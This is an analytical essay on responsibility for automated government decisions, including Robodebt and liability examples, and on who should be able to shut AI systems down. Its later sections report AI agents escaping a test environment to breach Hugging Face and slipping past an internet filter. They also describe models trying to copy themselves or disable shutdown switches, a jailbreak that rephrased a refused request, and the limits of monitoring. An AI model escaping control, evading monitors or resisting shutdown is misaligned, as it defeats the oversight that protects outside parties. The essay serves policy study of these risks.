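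The inquiry concluded in July 2023 that Withnell had deliberately misled Cabinet and that Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, knew the proposal was misleading. It found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, also knew this but stayed silent. It found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the law, a finding Morrison rejected. The inquiry also found against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, over false statements to the Ombudsman in 2017 about the legal advice.

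Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled other officials, that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by doing so. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct, a narrower question than whether they had done their jobs well. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. A criminal court could not use key admissions and statements they had made during the commission's investigation.

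The government began compensating people before officials were blamed. It started repaying the money in 2020 and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. After the inquiry revealed more about what officials had known, it agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. Taxpayers bore these costs, so the payments put little direct pressure on the officials responsible. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended changing the law so that former agency heads could face disciplinary findings, which they might otherwise avoid by leaving their jobs.

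Robodebt had no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, since officials knew how the method worked and had received legal warnings about it. Blame was hard to assign because two departments shared responsibility and some officials concealed what they knew.

### Is an automated letter a decision?

A person usually needs a decision to challenge, and an Australian case made it uncertain whether a computer-generated letter always counts as one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a letter saying he could settle his debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He borrowed money and paid, but the tax office then said he still owed interest. An official had entered details into a template for bulk letters and hadn't checked the letter before it went out.

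Two of the three appeal judges held that the tax office had made no decision to waive the remaining interest. They reasoned that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion and then express it, and the official had not reached the conclusion that the letter expressed. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the law had to adapt to automated decision-making and that an agency should not be able to disown what looked like its decision by later saying that nobody had thought about it. The High Court declined to hear an appeal.

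Under the majority's reasoning, a claimant refused by an automated system might have no decision to challenge. European data protection law, by contrast, gives people more protection when no human took part. But the judges were considering a mistaken letter, and they might reason differently about software that has legal authority to decide claims. Australian social security law already treats the output of an approved computer program as the decision of the responsible official. Any legislature that lets software decide benefit claims should enact a similar rule, so that claimants can challenge a refusal and know which office must answer for it.

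### When is failing to override a fault?

An overseer is at fault for leaving a wrong decision in place if she knew or should have known that it was probably wrong, and had the ability, time and authority to intervene. If one of these conditions was not met through no fault of her own, whoever caused that may be responsible. The cases differ on all four conditions.

| Overseer | Knowledge | Ability | Time | Authority |
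|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in Tempe | None until the last second, because she looked away | Trained, with working controls | About five seconds | Full |
| Robodebt compliance officer | Some recognised the fault | Could correct a debt if evidence arrived | Months or years | Could not stop averaging |
| Polish employment counsellor | Often uncertain | Little training | Interviews of about four minutes | Formal, but some managers forbade its use |

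Vasquez did not know that Herzberg was in the road, but she would have known if she had been watching. A person's ignorance does not excuse them if they caused it. Taylor knew about the fault but could not stop the scheme, and she reported the fault to people who might have been able to stop it.

Paul McBride, a senior official at Social Services, is a harder case. He and his colleagues had advised against averaging without a change in the law, and in January 2017 he learned that Human Services was using it anyway. He told the inquiry that he had no authority to intervene and that stopping the scheme was "not his responsibility" (The New Daily, 2023). If he had no authority, we cannot blame him for failing to stop it. But someone who cannot stop a system may still have a duty to warn those who can, and should warn them more persistently when the harm is more serious.

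We should judge an overseer by what she could have known at the time. At the benefits agency, the system errs so rarely that most doubts about its decisions turn out to be mistaken. An official who lets a decision stand despite a doubt may therefore have acted correctly, even if the decision later proves wrong. If the agency punished officials for every missed error but never for a mistaken override, they would soon overturn many correct decisions to protect themselves.

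Chiodo and colleagues sort oversight failures into five groups: faults in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and the surrounding circumstances. If an overseer has too little time or power, they count that as a workflow failure, even though it may look like the overseer's mistake. Investigators who start by asking why the overseer did not intervene could easily overlook the person who set the workload.

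### Who should be responsible?

Holding the individual overseer responsible gives her a reason to pay attention, but she usually cannot afford to compensate anyone and did not choose the software. She may also make defensive decisions, as bail judges seem to have done just before elections. Personal responsibility makes sense for carelessness or dishonesty, provided the overseer passes the four tests.

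The deployer's senior officer is a stronger candidate for general responsibility, because she controls staffing and targets and can stop the system. Britain's rules on written directions apply the same principle when they transfer responsibility from an official to the minister who overrules them. But a senior officer may never hear about a problem, or may arrange not to, so she should also answer for failing to monitor the system. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to do this monitoring.

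The developer can often prevent a technical fault at the lowest cost, since one repair protects every customer. But it should not pay for errors that arise because the agency ignored the developer's instructions or gave officials too little time. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from December 2026, cover software but would not help most benefit claimants. They provide compensation for injury and damage to property or data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a missed benefit payment.

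Under shared liability, a claimant can recover the full amount from either the agency or the developer, which then divide the cost between themselves. She does not have to prove which of them caused the fault. But each may take fewer precautions if it expects the other to pay, so their contract should say who must test, monitor and repair the software. Dividing the cost is also harder when people and machines work closely together. Chiodo and colleagues argue that more human involvement makes it easier to explain how a system reached a result, but harder to say who is responsible for it.

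Green would assign some responsibility before anyone uses the system. In his proposal, an agency must first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. It must then publish this justification, and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval. An algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy would not pass, even if a person oversaw every decision.

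Robodebt is a good test of this proposal. An honest justification would have included the 95% figure and the legal advice, and either should have stopped the scheme. But officials who hid averaging from Cabinet might have hidden it from the public too. Publication would at least have given welfare lawyers and academics a chance, before any notices went out, to ask how the software calculated debts. Approval in advance would not protect people from a faulty update years later. Many agencies would also struggle to collect the evidence Green wants, though he would probably reply that those agencies should not be using the algorithm.

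These approaches work best together. The agency should have to correct wrong decisions and compensate claimants, because it chose the software and claimants dealt with no one else. It can recover some of the money from the developer. Blame should depend on what each person knew and could have done.

### One wrong refusal and one faulty update

Suppose a claimant has €1,250.00 in savings, but the software reads the figure as €125,000 and refuses her claim. No official examines it. She appeals and wins three months later, after missing €2,400 in benefits and paying €60 in late fees on her rent.

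In the second case, the developer skips a test that its contract required, and a faulty update raises the error rate to 5%, or about 22.5 errors each working day. The agency's auditor confirms the fault at the end of the second day and tells the director. She leaves the software running for another 18 days to meet a processing target, and by then about 450 decisions are wrong. In this simplified example, all of them are refusals.

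| | One wrong refusal | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | The agency, with the developer's help | The director, in public, with a technical account from the developer |
| Correct | An official pays the missing €2,400 | The director stops the software, and the agency rechecks every claim since the update |
| Compensate | The agency pays the €60 | The agency pays first, then recovers a share from the developer |
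| Blame | Nobody, on these facts | The developer for skipping the test, the director for the delay |

In the first case, the error is one of the few the software makes even when it works normally, and no official knew about it. If the claimant had telephoned an official who saw the correct bank statement but did nothing, that official would be at fault. If the official had failed to act because of a daily quota, the manager who set it would share the blame.

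If the agency corrected only the faulty update's refusals that people appeal, many claimants would be left without money. The agency decided about 9,000 claims during those 20 days. Reassessing all of them by hand, at half an hour each, would take 4,500 hours. The agency could instead run them through the repaired software and have officials examine the roughly 450 results that change, which would take about 225 hours.

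If each wrongly refused claimant also lost €200 in fees and interest, the agency would owe €90,000 in compensation on top of the missing benefits. The first two days account for 45 errors, or €9,000, which the developer should repay in full. Both the skipped test and the director's delay contributed to the other €81,000. If the developer and the agency split that amount equally, the developer would pay €49,500 in total and the agency €40,500. Other splits could also be reasonable, and a court might assign more to the director because she knew about the fault.

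The officials had no authority to stop the software, and because each had only a few of the errors, they had little reason to suspect a common cause. The director had the knowledge, ability, time and authority to stop it from the end of the second day. The agency would pay its €40,500 from public funds, so the payment alone would not hold her to account. She should also have to explain the delay in public and face discipline for it.

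## Who should be able to shut an AI system down?

The developer should be able to stop its own AI system at any time, and a public authority should be able to order a stop if the developer will not act. The developer is usually faster and better informed, but stopping loses it money and perhaps its lead over competitors. In 2026 developers paused their own work several times, and the US government used export law to cut off users' access to two AI models. The system stopped in each case, but it was harder to know when a stop was needed and what evidence could justify it.

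### Pauses by developers

OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during their attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but it did not know they were responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Anadolu Agency, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

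A regulator with the power to order a shutdown could have done little that week, because it would have known about the break-in but not whose agents to stop.

OpenAI has since changed how its staff must respond to warnings. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparently dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company made that estimate knowing what the attack looked like.

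Monitoring can also miss a lot. In a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described 40 simulated attacks, each of which its monitoring system had ten chances to catch. It never caught 20 of them and caught eight every time. It must have caught each of the other 12 between one and nine times, so its overall catch rate was between

(8 × 10 + 12 × 1) ÷ 400 = 23% and (8 × 10 + 12 × 9) ÷ 400 = 47%.

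Anthropic designed these attacks specially, so the rate for ordinary misbehaviour could be quite different.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. It said it would resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

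These pauses show that a developer will sometimes accept a costly delay. But OpenAI acted after its agents had already gone beyond their limits, and it decides for itself when it is safe to resume.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). There is a reasonable argument for this, because a careful developer that stops alone may simply be overtaken by a less careful one. But every developer in a close race can make the same argument, and that is when they are most tempted to take risks. In August, however, Anthropic announced that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

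Even without competitors, a developer may pause too seldom because other people bear most of the harm. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a faulty system will cause $10 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $1 billion, and that a pause costs $100 million. Pausing prevents an expected loss of

0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million,

so it is worthwhile overall. But it saves the developer only 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million. The developer would have reason to pause only if it expected to pay for more than half the damage, or if someone else could order it to stop.

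### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to its two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the order, which was to "suspend all access" by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

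Within hours, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A customer's location or payment card does not establish citizenship. A French student in Ohio and her American flatmate might look identical to Anthropic, but the order covered only the student. Anthropic would have had to check identity documents to safely restore Americans' access.

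The government said it acted because someone had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

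Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, Anthropic also complained of a 90-minute ultimatum, said it had received no technical details and denied that anyone had genuinely asked it to cooperate. CEPA notes that American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

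CEPA's description of the jailbreak makes it sound mild. Researchers took code with known security flaws, added code with deliberately planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security problems. The model refused, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Anthropic showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, who concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity. Her argument is strong, because people who defend software need to find and repair flaws every day. But Anthropic chose her, and the same ability can help an attacker find flaws in someone else's software. The two sides' public accounts do not establish how much it would have helped attackers, which is the question that mattered.

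### An old power with a new purpose

Commerce relied on its power to control exports, which it had previously used on AI mainly to restrict chip sales. It used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a new licence requirement on one company without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time it had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

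Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that the letter cited. The first concerns military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, so it fits poorly with an order against every foreigner. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

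The main legal question is whether a model's answer to a user counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Giving a foreign employee a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would probably qualify. But a customer never sees the weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that the rules do not cover.

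Commerce could reply that customers can extract much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to reverse engineering. A skilled person can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases to foreigners exclude that version. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as instructions for an attack, might count as controlled technology. That theory is more plausible, but it would support controls on those answers better than it would support a ban on the whole model.

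A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 first, then those on Fable 5. The controls lasted 18 days. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* dates their end to 30 June and the return of access to 1 July.

As with the British minister's power to block Scottish bills, people had little warning of how a government might use this power. It also lacked the conditions that parliaments have set for overruling a central bank, such as a requirement to publish reasons. The letter was confidential, and the public learned of it because Anthropic announced it.

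That secrecy makes it hard to judge whether politics influenced the decision. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But OpenAI limited the release of its most advanced model after the White House raised similar concerns, so officials do not seem to have been worried only about Anthropic. A published standard would have let outsiders check whether the government treated the two companies alike.

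Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that independent assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill proposing a more specific power. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, but only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

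A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down. It would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order the company to act, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

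The bill lists four kinds of incident. In the first, the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism. In the third, its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

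Congressman Ted Lieu's office's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) presents the bill as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that an order requires an incident that has already occurred, but broader in that three of the four triggers have no minimum level of harm. For example, a shopping agent that kept buying the wrong brand against instructions might arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

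An order need not require a full shutdown. The secretary would have to consider rules requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. If a model began misusing its internet access, for example, the company might switch off that access and leave the rest of the system running.

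The company itself would carry out the order. It would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and officials would verify its compliance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

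Defying an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At $20 million a day, a company with revenue of $500 million a year would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with revenue of $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year, would lose a fifth of its revenue for as long as it refused to comply. The larger company might pay for a while if it thought the order was wrong, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

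Some of the bill's details could weaken it in an emergency. If "such technology" means a single model, the bill might not cover a model released in January until the following January, because the model would have earned nothing in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this when updating the definitions. The bill would also excuse a technical defect that a company repairs within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore find during a crisis that its shutdown control did not work and still avoid a violation, which is a reason for the rules to require regular drills.

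The bill also does little to limit an order once the secretary has issued it. It sets no expiry date and does not require the secretary to publish the order. The secretary must report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require Congress to vote. In Britain, by contrast, an order to the central bank lapses unless parliament approves it.

### Would it cover another Hugging Face attack?

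The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults), and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

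The government could reasonably have argued that the exception ended when the agents reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and an environment that agents have escaped is no longer controlled. But OpenAI could have argued that the evaluation still qualified as "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Even if the government had won that argument, it would still have had to show that the unreleased model counted.

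Some exception for testing makes sense. Developers test models by trying to make them conceal their abilities or resist shutdown, and if they had to report every success, they would have a reason to test less. Congress could keep the exception for behaviour that stays inside the test and remove it as soon as a system affects an outsider's computers. Congress would also need to cover models that a company uses only internally, because OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company before any customer could use the newer model.

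The bill would also have been a poor fit for the Fable 5 dispute. A jailbroken model that helps a hacker is doing what its user asks, so it may not be pursuing a goal of its own. Unless its unintended behaviour had caused deaths or major damage, the secretary might have had no incident to base an order on. The bill would leave Commerce's export powers in place, so a future government could send another letter.

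### Other shutdown proposals

In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed leaving the decision to developers. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that his AI Emergency Button Act would require an emergency switch in advanced AI models but make the companies responsible for using it. The bill would ensure that companies could stop their systems, but it would not give them any more reason to do so.

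Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul objected. He worried that an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The attempt failed without a vote on the bill's merits.

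The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in the same month. The title of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from an argument that highly capable systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. A British order could not easily stop a model running in an American data centre, but it could stop companies from offering that model in Britain and could apply to any data centre there. The argument is therefore a better reason not to rely on a national switch than not to have one.

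The European Union already has such a power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that the developer of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company that earns $36.5 billion a year, 3% would be about $1.1 billion, roughly the American fine for 55 days of noncompliance. But removing a model from the European market would not stop it from running elsewhere.

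| Power | Who would decide | What it would stop | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals | Used in June, lifted by 1 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Homeland Security Secretary | A covered company's system, wholly or partly | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Its own advanced model | Blocked in the Senate in September |
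| British kill switch | Government, as campaigners proposed | Not settled | Rejected by the government in September |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | A model's availability in the EU | In law |

Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before its term ended on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to introduce it again. The new Congress may be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but that it was still unclear what they would do about AI. Lieu will also be one of the party's leaders in the House.

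### What can a shutdown reach?

Axios points out that a powerful AI system runs on many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". People can stop it at several points, but stopping it at any one of them leaves something running.

| What they stop | How | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A user's access | The developer blocks an account, a group of users or everyone | The developer's own use of the model |
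| An agent's access | The deployer cancels its passwords and other credentials | The model, and any agent with other credentials |
| The model | The developer stops it from running on its servers | Copies on other people's computers |
| The hardware | The operator cuts the power, or chips refuse to run without a licence | Systems on other hardware |

The order of 12 June worked at the first level. Anthropic could comply within hours because customers reached the models through its servers. Blocking customers would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the agents belonged to OpenAI itself.

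An organisation that uses an AI agent can act at the second level without waiting for the developer. MuleSoft, a Salesforce-owned software company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. If the invented benefits agency used an agent to collect claimants' records, it could cut off the agent's access to the agency's database and leave its other software running. MuleSoft says the block works even if an agent tries to evade it. But the Hugging Face attackers used stolen credentials, which a deployer might not know it had to cancel.

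Control over hardware could let a public authority shut down a model even if its developer refused to cooperate. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. If the authority let the licence expire, the model would lose its computing power. The think tank acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need better protection against tampering, and that countries would have to coordinate to put the technology in every advanced chip. Licensing would also not affect chips already in use that can run without a licence.

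None of these measures can recall a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model, and the developer may not know who has a copy. A California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 reflected this limit, since its shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control. For a model with published weights, the most important decision therefore comes before release. A developer can also lose control of a model if someone steals the weights, or if a system manages to copy itself to another computer.

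Semafor warns that capable models may know they can be switched off and might copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch. It reports that people have already caught models trying all three. These attempts give developers a reason to keep the shutdown control where the model cannot reach it and to use it at the first sign of interference, although an attempt in an experiment does not show that a model could succeed against a well-defended company.

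### Misuse, disruption and attack

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* stresses that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power in Lieu's bill. Supporters can answer that a president can already punish a developer with less suitable tools, as the export letter showed, and that a law with defined triggers and access to a court would restrain him more. I find this convincing only if the new law also limits those tools, which Lieu's bill does not do.

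Publicity may not be enough of a restraint. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of American adults wanted AI developers to pause. A politician who shut down an unpopular company's model might gain support even if the evidence was weak. A court could be a stronger restraint, but it would have to act quickly. The June controls ended after 18 days, and Lieu's bill would give a company up to 60 days just to ask for judicial review.

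Shutdown also harms people who have nothing to do with the fault. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Anthropic's objection to the recall of a product used by "hundreds of millions of people". Allied governments lost access to Mythos 5, which many had been using to look for weaknesses in critical systems. A week earlier, the White House had issued a memorandum aimed at preventing any company from disabling an AI system that American forces depend on. Allies had good reason to want the same assurance, and Just Security reports that the recall order added to European worries about relying on American technology.

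TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises similar concerns about businesses that rely on one model. These businesses can reduce the disruption from a shutdown by keeping a second model ready, just as the benefits agency needs staff who can decide claims by hand. Without such backups, the power to shut the model down may become less credible as the model spreads, because a shutdown would do more harm with each new hospital or bank that depends on it. An earlier version of the same model is a useful backup only if it does not have the same fault.

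An attacker who forged a shutdown order or broke into the control might also disable services across a country without damaging any of them directly. Lieu's bill limits this danger by leaving the controls with each company, so the government would have no single control that could stop every model. Licensed chips would be more exposed, because someone who stole the licensing keys, or a failure to renew them, might stop many systems at once. Requiring two people to confirm an order would make a false shutdown less likely but would cause some delay in a real emergency.

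Critics could fairly add that a kill switch may reassure the public too much, as Green argues human oversight of government algorithms does. Voters may not realise that Washington's power to switch off dangerous AI does not cover published weights, foreign models or, perhaps, a company's internal tests. CEPA expects Chinese models to match Fable 5 within months, and an American order would not stop them. A partial power can still prevent a great deal of harm if the most dangerous systems run on a few companies' servers, but it is a poor reason to relax the rules on testing models before release.

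If a government does hold this power, the first few days are the most urgent, and nobody may yet know how serious the fault is. A short order could be justified on weaker evidence than a long one, because a mistaken two-day suspension does much less damage than a mistaken ban of several months. Congress could let the secretary act alone for a week, then require a judge with access to the technical evidence to approve any extension. The developer would meanwhile have a reason to share what it knew, since it would be best placed to show that the system was safe to restart.
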